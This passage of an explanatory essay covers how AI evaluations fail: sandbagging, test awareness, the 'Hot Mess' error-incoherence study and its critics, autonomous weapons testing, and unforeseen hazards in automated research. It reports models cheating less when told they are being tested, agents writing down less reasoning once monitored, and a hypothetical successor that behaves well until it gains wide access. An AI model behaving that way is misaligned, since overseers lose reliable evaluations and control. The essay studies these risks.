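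Sandbagging can still mislead an evaluator, since deliberate failure looks exactly like incompetence. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of an AISI report, says that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted, but that AISI had seen no evidence of them attempting it spontaneously.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports experiments that directly changed a model's awareness of being tested. Removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding it reduced that behaviour. These results are better evidence than a correlation that models behave well because they notice a test. A correlation could arise simply because the most obvious tests are also the easiest to behave well in.

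*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports a similar result from a simpler experiment that tempted models to cheat at a task. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement hardly changed the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, a developer who labelled its test this way would have measured about a fifth of Fable 5.2's real cheating rate.

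Awareness of being tested is now common among AI models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in a pre-release test by AISI. The same article reports that OpenAI found its agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning once they learned that a program was monitoring them. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes similar awareness in several leading Chinese models.

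These changes also affect the tools evaluators would use to check a model's aim. Much of what evaluators know about a model's reasons comes from reading the text in which it works through a problem. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), written for AISI, reported in December 2026 that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

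How often a model notices a test is weak evidence of how much noticing changes its behaviour, since the model might merely mention the test. Anthropic found signs that awareness of being tested had influenced a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result, or in which direction.

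Recognising a test also can't give a model an ability it lacks. A model that miscounts letters will still miscount them when it recognises a test, and image software that overlooks a tumour in ordinary use will overlook it in a test too. Test awareness therefore has little effect on ordinary tests of knowledge and perception. It does affect tests of things a model can do but may not do, such as checking its work, following tedious rules or admitting a failure. Failures to do these things account for many of the accidents with AI agents.

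Developers can measure the effect by running the same task with and without signs of a test, as peralice did. A large difference shows the test results can't be trusted. A small difference is harder to interpret, because a model that treats almost every run as a possible test may do the same with the unmarked version. Records of how the model behaves with real customers are a better comparison, but they exist only after someone has started to rely on the model.

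## Do models fail at random or in a consistent direction?

Evaluators who can't see why a system failed can still learn whether the failure is consistent by running the same task again. A triage assistant that gives a patient the same wrong rating every time has a fixed tendency, but if the rating changes from run to run, the error was partly random. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this idea to study whether very capable AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing goals nobody intended, or by being a "hot mess" whose actions don't serve any goal.

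### Splitting error into bias and variance

The researchers split a model's error on a question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one. In this sense it has nothing to do with prejudice. Variance is how much the individual answers scatter around their own average. Error incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

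error incoherence = variance ÷ error

Suppose the right answer is 0, and three models answer the question many times:

| Model's answers | Average answer | Bias² | Variance | Squared error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 or −1, equally often | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 three times in four, otherwise −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |

All three models have the same amount of error, because every answer misses by 1. The first model's error is entirely consistent and the second's is entirely random. The third clearly leans towards 1, yet three-quarters of its error counts as incoherent.

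The measure is even simpler for a test that a model can only pass or fail. If the model fails in a fraction q of its runs, its error is q, its squared bias is q² and its variance is q(1 − q), so:

error incoherence = q(1 − q) ÷ q = 1 − q

A model that fails a test in one run out of ten has an incoherence of 0.9 on that test, and one that always fails has an incoherence of 0. The consistency score in the Princeton study uses the same variance but doesn't divide it by the error.

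Statisticians usually estimate variance by training a model many times, as D'Amour and colleagues did with their 50 image classifiers. Hägele and colleagues instead asked each trained model the same question repeatedly, so the variance they measured comes from randomness in how the model writes its answer and, on some tasks, from changes to the examples in the prompt.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

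The study tested three models that were at the frontier in summer 2025 (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini) and the open Qwen3 family. The models answered difficult science questions from the GPQA benchmark, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and questions about AI safety, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. They also tried to fix problems in real software from SWE-Bench. Each model attempted each task at least 30 times, or at least 15,000 attempts on the 500 SWE-Bench tasks used.

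A model's errors were more incoherent on questions it reasoned about for longer. Errors were also more incoherent on coding tasks that took more actions. In one extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about disconnection on almost every run.

Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check this, the researchers split the runs on each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Errors were much more incoherent in the longer runs, although accuracy was about the same in both groups.

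By contrast, giving a model a larger reasoning budget raised accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. So more reasoning doesn't necessarily make errors less consistent, and an unusually long run may just be a sign that the model is struggling.

### Larger models

Larger models made fewer errors, but whether those errors were more consistent depended on the task. As Qwen3 models grew, up to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more consistent on easy MMLU questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models followed a similar pattern, but the errors of Meta's Llama 3 models on the hardest questions didn't become less consistent with size. How long a model reasoned predicted the consistency of its errors better than its size did.

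A model can have less bias and less variance than a smaller one and still be more incoherent, meaning that variance makes up a larger share of its error. For example, if a small model has a squared bias of 0.4 and a variance of 0.2, and a larger one has 0.1 and 0.15, total error falls from 0.6 to 0.25, but the share from variance rises from a third to 60%. Something like this happened on the hardest questions, where increasing model size reduced bias faster than variance.

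Hägele and colleagues saw the same thing more clearly in tiny models they trained themselves, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters. The models learned to imitate an optimiser, a program that looks for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface by taking small steps downhill. Each model then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, relying on its own predictions. Larger models came closer to the lowest point, and bias fell much faster than variance as the models grew. The researchers conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

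They also cite a survey from *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, an essay by one of them, Sohl-Dickstein (2023). Volunteers listed 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models. Five other people ranked the list by intelligence, and six more ranked it by coherence, meaning how well a single set of goals explained each one's behaviour. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. This is weak evidence about AI. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of the essay pointed out that simple behaviour is easier to describe as the pursuit of one goal. Even a ball rolling downhill fits that description. A clever system may therefore rank as less coherent just because its behaviour is complicated, which doesn't make it any less dangerous.

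### Combining several answers

Averaging a model's answers to repeated runs of the same question can reduce variable errors. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size, and the bias stayed the same.

If a model has a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, averaging ten answers cuts the variance to 0.03. The error drops from 0.4 to 0.13, and incoherence drops from 75% to 23%. The error can't fall below 0.1, however many answers the user averages.

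Hägele and colleagues consider averaging the results of several copies impractical for agents that act in the world, because their actions often can't be undone. If nine copies of a coding agent would leave a database alone but the tenth deletes it, averaging their results afterward won't restore it. A company could have several copies vote on each action before it takes effect, but that would multiply the cost of every step in a long task.

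### The industrial-accident prediction

Much of the worry about misalignment assumes that a highly intelligent system will pursue its goals highly consistently. Sohl-Dickstein questioned this in 2023 because people are intelligent yet often undermine their own aims. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, he thought "industrial accidents or misinformation" more likely than a single misaligned AI taking control.

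The researchers behind the 2026 study draw a similar conclusion from their measurements. They expect that as more capable models take on longer tasks, more of their failures will be incoherent and so resemble industrial accidents. Hägele and colleagues' blog post gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

Models might fail at random for two reasons. A language model produces text or actions one step at a time, and developers have to train it to steer those steps towards a goal. Random errors also tend to build up over a long task unless something corrects them.

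The researchers used tasks with clear right answers, so they could not show what happens when developers reward the wrong thing. In that case, a more capable model may pursue the wrong thing more consistently. The researchers therefore don't conclude that bad goals are harmless, and they want more research on mistakes in the goals that developers train for and on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its training measures success.

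If the prediction is right, there is less reason to concentrate on misalignment, which Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend, because more of the danger would come from failures that neither people nor the AI system intended. Ordinary testing might still not prevent those failures.

### What the critics object to

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM strongly criticizes the paper, pointing out that incoherence describes the make-up of errors, not their size. A rock would count as highly coherent because it always does the same thing. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an incoherence score of almost 1, although it hardly ever errs. RobertM sees no reason to find such a score reassuring, since a system could have one and still be powerful enough to take over from people.

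One of the paper's authors replied that the score is some comfort, because when such a model did pursue a goal it wasn't trained for, it would be less likely to pursue the same goal in every copy and at every moment. The author added that a rock has no score until someone defines what it is supposed to achieve.

RobertM also objects to equating bias with misalignment. The smallest optimiser models were biased because they lacked the skill to follow the path, not because they had a different goal. A model can also be biased because it lacks a fact and always fills the gap in the same way. Conversely, deliberate cheating can count as incoherent. In peralice's experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, and the pass-or-fail formula counts 66% of that error as incoherent, even if the model cheated knowingly each time. Measuring incoherence therefore can't establish whether a harm was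 a mistake or misalignment in DeepMind's sense.

RobertM complained that the paper in effect rules out models that deliberately hide their aims, and remarked to another commenter that such a model could look friendly for as long as anyone was measuring it. The author replied that such a model would show up as biased, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That reply works only if the model acts on its hidden aim during the test, which a sandbagging model would avoid doing.

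The argument about scale is harder to settle. RobertM notes that incoherence stayed level or fell with size in most of the experiments, and that it fell in four of the five groups of questions for Gemma 3. RobertM also argues that the experiments would not justify the paper's conclusions about future alignment problems even if incoherence had risen with size. The author defended extrapolation in general, arguing that trends measured in small models have often continued in much larger ones and that such measurements are a better guide than thought experiments. But a trend must be clear to be extrapolated, and the relationship with scale, which the author described as complex, is much less clear than the relationship with length of reasoning.

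A commenter who defended the paper gave a better reason to think the measure is relevant. Some researchers expect an AI system's abilities to carry over to new situations more reliably than its intended goals do. If so, a capable system in a new situation should fail skilfully and consistently, like the CoinRun agent that kept running past the coin. If powerful systems mostly fail inconsistently, that is some evidence against this theory, though the commenter wasn't sure how strong.

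*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions that paper's clearest finding, that longer runs produce more scattered answers. For many questions, a short chain of plausible reasoning may lead to only one or two of the possible answers, while a long chain could justify almost any of them. The extra scatter in longer runs would then come from the questions rather than the models. Comparing runs on the same question doesn't rule this out.

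*Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values distort their numerical estimates, shows how such correlations can mislead. In most of the models tested, longer reasoning went with less distortion, but the researchers suggest that a model's first estimate may explain both. When that estimate fell on the side of a threshold that the model disfavoured, the model tended to reason for longer and end up less biased.

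The objection matters more for predicting how future models will behave than for using run length as a warning sign. Future models may face different questions, but an unusually long run is a reason to check the answer, whether the problem is in the model or in the question.

### What the researchers revised

The authors accepted part of the criticism in their first reply to RobertM. They agreed that some of their writing overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence, and that "coherence" was a confusing name. They had measured only whether errors agree across repeated runs, not how often a model errs or whether its errors within a single run are in the same direction.

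*Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines another kind of coherence, that of an agent's strategy across different tasks. It found that an agent can behave consistently when it repeats a task and still lack a coherent strategy across tasks. Evidence that a model's errors are incoherent in one sense therefore doesn't show that the model is incoherent in the others.

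The revised blog post uses the term "error incoherence", which concerns what errors look like, not how often they occur. It describes the relationship between error incoherence and intelligence as inconsistent. The authors also softened their claim about the industrial-accident prediction, changing "our results are evidence" to "a piece of evidence". The prediction remains in the post and in the abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

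### Evidence from other studies

Several other studies have found that the errors of larger or more capable models are more consistent, at least on questions with short answers. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes on science and trivia questions. Whenever a model's main answer was wrong, they sampled 15 more answers. If all 16 meant the same thing, they called the error self-consistent. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their total.

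*Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) looked at questions where a model's most common answer was wrong. The wrong answers were often concentrated on a single option, and more so in larger models. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that on a set of mathematics problems, wrong answers were more often the same in models that reason before answering than in models that don't.

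These results fit some of Hägele and colleagues' findings better than their main conclusion. They also found that larger models make more consistent errors on easy questions, and that errors are slightly more consistent with larger reasoning budgets. Their prediction is based on difficult tasks with many steps, which the other studies mostly didn't test.

On such tasks, models often pass on some runs and fail on others. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a mid-range coding model five times on each of 32 test cases. The model passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16.

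More capable models can still be more consistent than older ones on the same task. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) had AI agents judge from simulated data whether investment returns were predictable. When returns were not predictable, each of three recent frontier models reached the same conclusion in all three runs on 70% to 85% of the samples. Qwen3-32B, the largest Qwen model in the hot mess study, did so on 45%. Two runs of a frontier model on identical data still disagreed 12% to 20% of the time.

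### What repeated runs can reveal

Repeating a test is a good way to find errors that vary between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), agents had to process an expense claim using ordinary business software. One model, Qwen, scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third, while another, Doubao, scored 0.10 on all three. A tester who saw only the third run would have thought the two equally bad. But Qwen had nearly completed the task once, so its user might get a good result by trying again and checking the work, while Doubao's user would need to change something else.

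Disagreement between runs can also warn of errors when nobody knows the right answer. Mehta's *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required looking things up. Models were right 82% to 87% of the time when their runs on a question took at most two different routes, but only 41% to 65% of the time when they took four or more. A company could use this to decide which cases a person should check, but it would miss errors in the consistent cases, where models were still wrong 13% to 18% of the time.

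Tan and colleagues tested a check of this kind, which flags an answer if repeated answers differ in meaning. They scored it by how often it rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. At the lower end it did worse than guessing, because it treated consistency as a sign that the answer was right.

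A consistent error may appear only in certain conditions. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 language models 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, sometimes with an irrelevant passage added. The passage caused errors in the models' reasoning, but their answers stayed well explained and repeatable. Testers who used only the exam without the passage could have repeated it many times without finding this weakness.

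Whether a model fails at random or in a consistent direction affects how testers should divide their test runs. Suppose a hospital has time for 15,000 runs, and its triage assistant always underrates patients who take a certain drug, which one patient in 1,000 takes. If the hospital picks 500 cases at random and runs each one 30 times, there is a 61% chance that none of the cases involves the drug, and then the repeats can't reveal the error. If it runs 15,000 different cases once each, about 15 will involve the drug. If the assistant instead had a one in 1,000 chance of a random error on every run, both plans would be equally likely to reveal it.

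Testing a new case is at least as useful for finding failures as repeating an old one. But someone has to write each new case and work out the right answer, while a repeat takes very little work. The hospital can also use repeats to tell which kind of failure it has found, and so which remedy might work.

Taking a majority vote over a model's answers helps only if the model is usually right, because voting makes its usual answer even more common, whether or not that answer is correct. On a yes-or-no question that a model gets right 60% of the time, a majority of three independent answers is right 65% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time.

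Asking a different model may work better against consistent errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. They also improved the detection of such errors by combining signals from inside both models. However, both models date from 2024, and the overlap may be greater between newer ones. Hägele and colleagues cite research showing that larger models tend to make more similar errors, even when they come from different companies.

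## Could a mistake with no bad intent cause a catastrophe?

If several models make the same mistake, checking one against another won't reveal it. The harm it does depends on what people let the models control. Shah and colleagues think it "relatively implausible" that a mistake by itself could cause severe harm, meaning harm to humanity as a whole. They see the greatest danger in military applications and in research that could produce harmful technologies. They don't list AI safety research, where AI systems may give answers that nobody can check.

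*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that an AI system could cause a catastrophe without being conscious or hostile. But it also warns against treating evidence of serious harm as evidence of a complete path to disaster. To cause a catastrophe, a failure has to affect the outside world, spread widely and continue despite people's attempts to stop it, and each of those conditions needs its own argument. A drone that kills a family by mistake has affected the outside world but has not met the other two conditions.

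### Competition and weapons testing

Competition gives armed forces a reason to use AI before they trust it. Suppose two rival countries have each built an autonomous weapon, and another year of testing would cut each country's chance of a terrible accident from 5% to 1%. If only one country waits, its chance of losing a war rises by ten percentage points and its rival's falls by ten. If both wait or neither does, neither gains an advantage. A country that considers an accident and a defeat equally bad will use its weapon now, whatever it expects its rival to do, because waiting would reduce its risk of an accident by only four points and increase its risk of defeat by ten. If both countries reason this way, each faces a 5% chance of an accident instead of 1%.

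The US government is trying to get new military technology into use faster. In June 2026 President Trump directed the military to speed up its adoption of AI, according to Weaver's *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (2026). In September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, explains that the command is meant to fix a purchasing system that can't keep up with technology. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes a November memo aimed at the long approval processes for weapons that shoot down drones.

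These measures don't show that anyone is testing weapons less, since approvals can be slow for other reasons. More direct evidence came in May 2025, when Hegseth ordered the Pentagon office that oversees realistic testing of new weapons to cut its staff by about half. He called the functions he was cutting redundant.

The American rules for autonomous weapons are demanding on paper. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The 2023 version required developers to verify the hardware and software, and to test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. They had to test it again if the system changed, for example through machine learning. Senior officials had to review most such weapons before development and again before use.

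This goes beyond ordinary robustness testing, which assumes that nobody is trying to make the system fail. But the deputy defense secretary could waive the senior review for an urgent military need, and competition makes many needs seem urgent.

The rules also depend on which weapons count as autonomous, and Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what the term means. If software picks targets and a soldier approves each one after a two-second glance, the weapon might escape the strictest review because a person formally makes the decision, even though the software does nearly all the targeting. European law doesn't fill this gap, because the EU's AI Act excludes defence entirely, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*.

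### Why combat is hard to reproduce in tests

Militaries can't recreate a war to test an AI weapon, whereas a company can test a delivery robot on the streets where it will work. Testers can't let an experimental weapon choose between real soldiers and civilians, so they use dummies, recordings and simulations. Enemies also change their behaviour once they see how a weapon works. They may jam its signals, set out decoys or dress as civilians, and tests done before the war won't include tricks that nobody had thought of. Even after a real strike, investigators may not be able to reach the site and find out who died, so the military may never learn that the weapon made a mistake.

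A weapon can also become more dangerous in the field without becoming less accurate. Suppose a drone correctly classifies 99% of soldiers and 99% of civilians. On a test range where half the human figures represent soldiers, it would be right about 99% of the figures it identifies as soldiers. In a town of 10,000 people, 100 of whom are enemy soldiers, a drone with the same accuracy would correctly identify 99 soldiers but also mistake 99 of the 9,900 civilians for soldiers, so half of the people it attacked would be civilians.

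Testers can allow for this if they know roughly how many soldiers the drone will meet. In a war, they may not know.

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer and chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that the evaluations AI companies run fall well short of the standards for safety-critical systems such as nuclear plants. Engineers of such systems first define what the system is for and the conditions in which it has to work, then gather evidence that dangerous failures in those conditions are rare enough. A general-purpose model has no such definition, so a good benchmark score is little evidence of how it would perform in a targeting system. Khlaaf and her colleague Sarah Myers West have warned that governments and companies are letting these weaker evaluations replace established military standards.

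DeepMind's argument depends on people continuing to apply safety engineering to AI. If Khlaaf is right, they have already stopped doing so in some of the most dangerous uses. A defender of ordinary testing can answer that people should apply the old standards, but a general-purpose model might then be unable to meet them at all.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The reliability of AI became a public dispute in February 2026, when the Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. As he explained in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans, which he considered incompatible with democratic values, or fully autonomous weapons.

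Amodei's main objection to fully autonomous weapons was about competence. He accepted that they might one day be critical to national defence, but wrote that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He also doubted that, without proper oversight, the weapons could match the judgement of trained soldiers. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

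The government threatened to end Anthropic's contract. According to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026), it gave the company until that Friday to agree. Amodei wrote that it had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove the safeguards, and to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label no American company had ever received. The government applied that label in March.

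Courts have disagreed about whether that was lawful. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and Morse expects the full court to grant one (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

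The government's case was also about reliability. Hegseth argued that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations, and the majority took seriously the possibility that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and make an important operation fail. While the Pentagon fears such shutdowns, Anthropic fears that a model will attack when it shouldn't. A commander would want tests for both, because training a model to refuse less often could reduce the risk of shutdowns but increase the risk of wrongful attacks.

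The appeals court ruled on whether the designation was reasonable, not on whether Claude can choose targets reliably. Amodei's statement gives no failure rates, and more capable models have come out since. The Princeton finding that agents often fail at tasks they have already solved supports his view, though none of those tasks involved weapons.

One developer's refusal also has a limited effect if others will supply the same service. Constantin reports that 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic by September.

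### From an accident to a war

Even a badly tested drone is unlikely to harm humanity as a whole. Williams and Yampolskiy argue that autonomous weapons make accidents more dangerous because a machine designed to kill can do far more harm when something goes wrong. But a single drone has limited range and ammunition. Its mistake would become a catastrophe only if it started or escalated a war, most plausibly between countries with nuclear weapons.

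Automated systems have made mistakes that could have led to catastrophe, without any bad intent. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, stopped the error from going further by judging it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the system. Its designers had not allowed for that combination of sun, cloud and satellite position, and nobody had tampered with it.

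In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping committed to keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Their commitment is a statement, not a treaty, and it gives neither country a way to inspect the other's systems.

It also covers only the decision itself, while the Soviet system in 1983 only supplied a warning. A president who receives an AI assessment that missiles are almost certainly on their way, and has ten minutes to decide, is formally in control but may have no good grounds for disagreeing with it. A stronger rule would also require evidence from a separate source, such as ground radar, before anyone acted on an AI system's warning.

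### Discoveries whose danger nobody foresaw

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. In principle, biologists could build a bacterium from the opposite forms. Such "mirror life" could be useful for making drugs from mirror-image molecules, which might last longer because the body's enzymes have trouble breaking them down.

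The same property could make mirror life disastrous. Immune systems recognise many bacteria by the shape of their molecules, and so do the viruses that prey on bacteria. A mirror bacterium might therefore infect people, animals and plants with little to stop it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of this in *Science*, including some who had worked towards creating mirror life. Shah and colleagues suggest that if no one had given such a warning, an AI system doing research might have developed mirror life without understanding the risk.

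An accuracy test would not have prevented this. Suppose a company asks an AI system to design a bacterium that produces a long-lasting drug, and scores each design on the drug's yield and purity and on how well the bacteria survive. A mirror bacterium could get the highest score. Testers can only score what they have thought of measuring, so a hazard nobody knows about doesn't affect the score. A shield has the same weakness, because its designers have to specify which actions are dangerous.

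People have made this kind of mistake without AI. In the late 1920s, chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators, to replace gases that were poisonous or flammable. CFCs were neither, so they were a great improvement by the standards of the time. But no test of a refrigerator would have revealed that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, didn't warn of this danger until 1974.

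By DeepMind's definitions, damage that builds up over decades is a structural risk rather than a mistake, because people have time to respond. Countries responded to CFCs, for example, by agreeing in 1987 to phase them out. An organism that multiplies by itself could leave much less time to respond.

Faster research could shorten the time further. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate by Moorhouse and MacAskill that AI has a better than even chance of producing at least a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. The warning about CFCs came more than 40 years after their invention. If new products spread ten times as fast, an equally useful warning would have to come within about five years. AI could speed up the search for hazards too, but better research can't make a slow change in the atmosphere appear sooner.

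Whether overseers can prevent such a discovery depends on what the AI system knows. As a remedy for misalignment, Shah and colleagues propose "informed oversight", in which the overseer learns everything the system knows about its own output. An overseer might ask the system to describe a plan's main side effects. The system would either answer honestly or decide to hide them, and that decision would appear in its internal processing.

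But they accept that this fails if the system doesn't know about the side effect. Their example is a new compound with unexpectedly destructive properties, like Kurt Vonnegut's fictional ice-nine, which freezes any water it touches. Nobody could find the danger by examining the system, because the system contains no information about it.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth described a different case in *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020). Someone asks an AI system for a cheap fusion generator, builds it, finds that it works and publishes the plans. Other people can easily turn the design into a bomb. The system would have said so if anyone had asked, but nobody did. A routine question about side effects and misuse would have prevented this accident, but would not have helped in the ice-nine case.

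Some precautions work even if nobody knows what the hazard is. Researchers can make a new compound in tiny amounts, keep a new organism in a sealed laboratory, and ask outside specialists to look for dangers before anyone produces more. Mirror life is an encouraging example, since biologists recognised the danger by reasoning before anyone had built a mirror organism. A more capable AI system might foresee such dangers better than people, which supports DeepMind's view that greater capability reduces mistakes.

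Developers could partly test that ability by, for example, training a model only on texts from before 1974 and asking it what might go wrong with CFCs. A good answer would show that the model can foresee a hazard people later discovered, but not that it would notice one they have missed.

### Questions without an answer key

Sometimes people know which question matters but can't safely check the answer. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. They correctly concluded that it couldn't, but they could only fully test that conclusion by setting off the bomb.

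The scientists who designed the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, which the United States tested in 1954, were among the best in the world and wanted to get the calculation right. But they wrongly assumed that one form of the lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. The bomb released 15 megatons of energy instead of the predicted six, and fallout reached inhabited islands.

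Robustness testing gives no direct evidence about such questions, because testers can't mark an answer wrong unless they know the right one. For the triage assistant, experienced clinicians can agree on how urgent a case is. But nobody knows whether a training method will keep a far more capable AI system honest. Testers can reword the question and see whether the answer changes, but an AI system could give the same wrong answer every time.

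Wei Dai raised the same problem about human values in an objection to Shah. Dai agreed that an AI system could easily realise it should help people understand their values, but thought helping them would be much harder. Mathematicians can check proofs and scientists can run experiments, but philosophers have no agreed method of settling what is valuable. An AI system could therefore become excellent at engineering, where it gets clear feedback, while remaining poor at philosophy.

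Dai also pointed out that a helpful AI system might exploit people's weaknesses without meaning to. If it searches a huge number of possible futures for the one people will like best, it may find one that appeals to a flaw in their judgement, much as the Go adversary found positions that KataGo misjudged. People might then approve a future they would have rejected if they had understood it better, and their approval would look like a good test result.

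Vanessa Kosoy gave Shah a stranger example of how a well-meaning AI system could cause a catastrophe. Suppose the system wrongly concludes that it is living in a simulation, and takes a drastic, irreversible step that would benefit its user if that were true but is disastrous in the real world. Asking the user first might not help, because the system might wrongly predict that the user would agree, or someone might have manipulated the user.

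Shah accepted that flawed reasoning could lead to catastrophe in this way, but saw no argument that it was likely. The first very capable AI systems might never think about simulations. Kosoy replied that even an unlikely risk can be urgent if the stakes are high enough and a solution would take a long time. Her example is speculative, but it requires no bad intent, and testers checking ordinary tasks would be unlikely to find such a belief.

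### Mistakes in automated safety research

AI companies may have to rely on answers they can't fully check. Shah and colleagues consider it plausible that AI systems will speed up AI research so much that people have very little time to react to new problems. They expect that AI systems would then have to do more of the safety work. They also see no fundamental barrier to AI surpassing human level, and they recognise that a system becomes harder to supervise as it grows more capable than its supervisor.

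Suppose an AI system proposes a training method to keep its successor honest. The argument for the method contains a subtle error that the system hasn't noticed. The human reviewers, who are short of time and know less about the subject than the system, find the argument convincing. The company uses the method, and the successor learns aims that nobody intended. If the successor can also tell when it is being tested, it may behave well until it has wide access to the company's computers.

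In this story, a system that is trying to help makes a mistake that leads to misalignment. Shah had conceded that a well-motivated system might build a badly motivated successor. This could happen if the system wanted its successor to be safe but lacked the skill to make it safe.

Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) argues that the greatest danger from AI lies in situations where people can't solve problems the way engineers usually do, by building something, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. Where that method works, people will probably manage. It fails if people can't see the problem, or if the first serious failure leaves no chance to try again. For example, people might not notice a flaw in the method used to train a very powerful successor AI until it caused a failure they couldn't recover from.

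*The Case Against AI Control Research* (Wentworth, 2025) argues that AI is more likely to cause disaster through "slop", work that looks good to people but is wrong, than through deliberate scheming. Training can encourage slop, just as it can encourage confident guessing. Such a trained tendency might count as misalignment under DeepMind's broad definition. An honest error that no reviewer could have caught would not count, but it could do the same damage.

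A successor trained with a flawed method would still have to get past the monitoring and access limits that Shah and colleagues recommend before it could cause a catastrophe. These defences are weaker if the AI system that proposed the training method also designed the monitoring, because the same misunderstanding could affect both.

How much to worry also depends on the kind of research. In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes experimental work from conceptual work. If an AI system claims that a new method makes models cheat less, people can repeat the experiment and count how often the models cheat. An argument about how a system would behave once it could take power is much harder to judge, because nobody can safely test it. Carlsmith suggests that automating the experimental work first could help people evaluate the conceptual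 work later.

### Making the answers easier to check

One approach is to break a difficult argument into parts that people can check. A reviewer who can't judge a 200-page safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) may be able to judge whether one experiment supports one claim. A second AI system can look for the weakest step and explain it, so the reviewer has to settle only that point.

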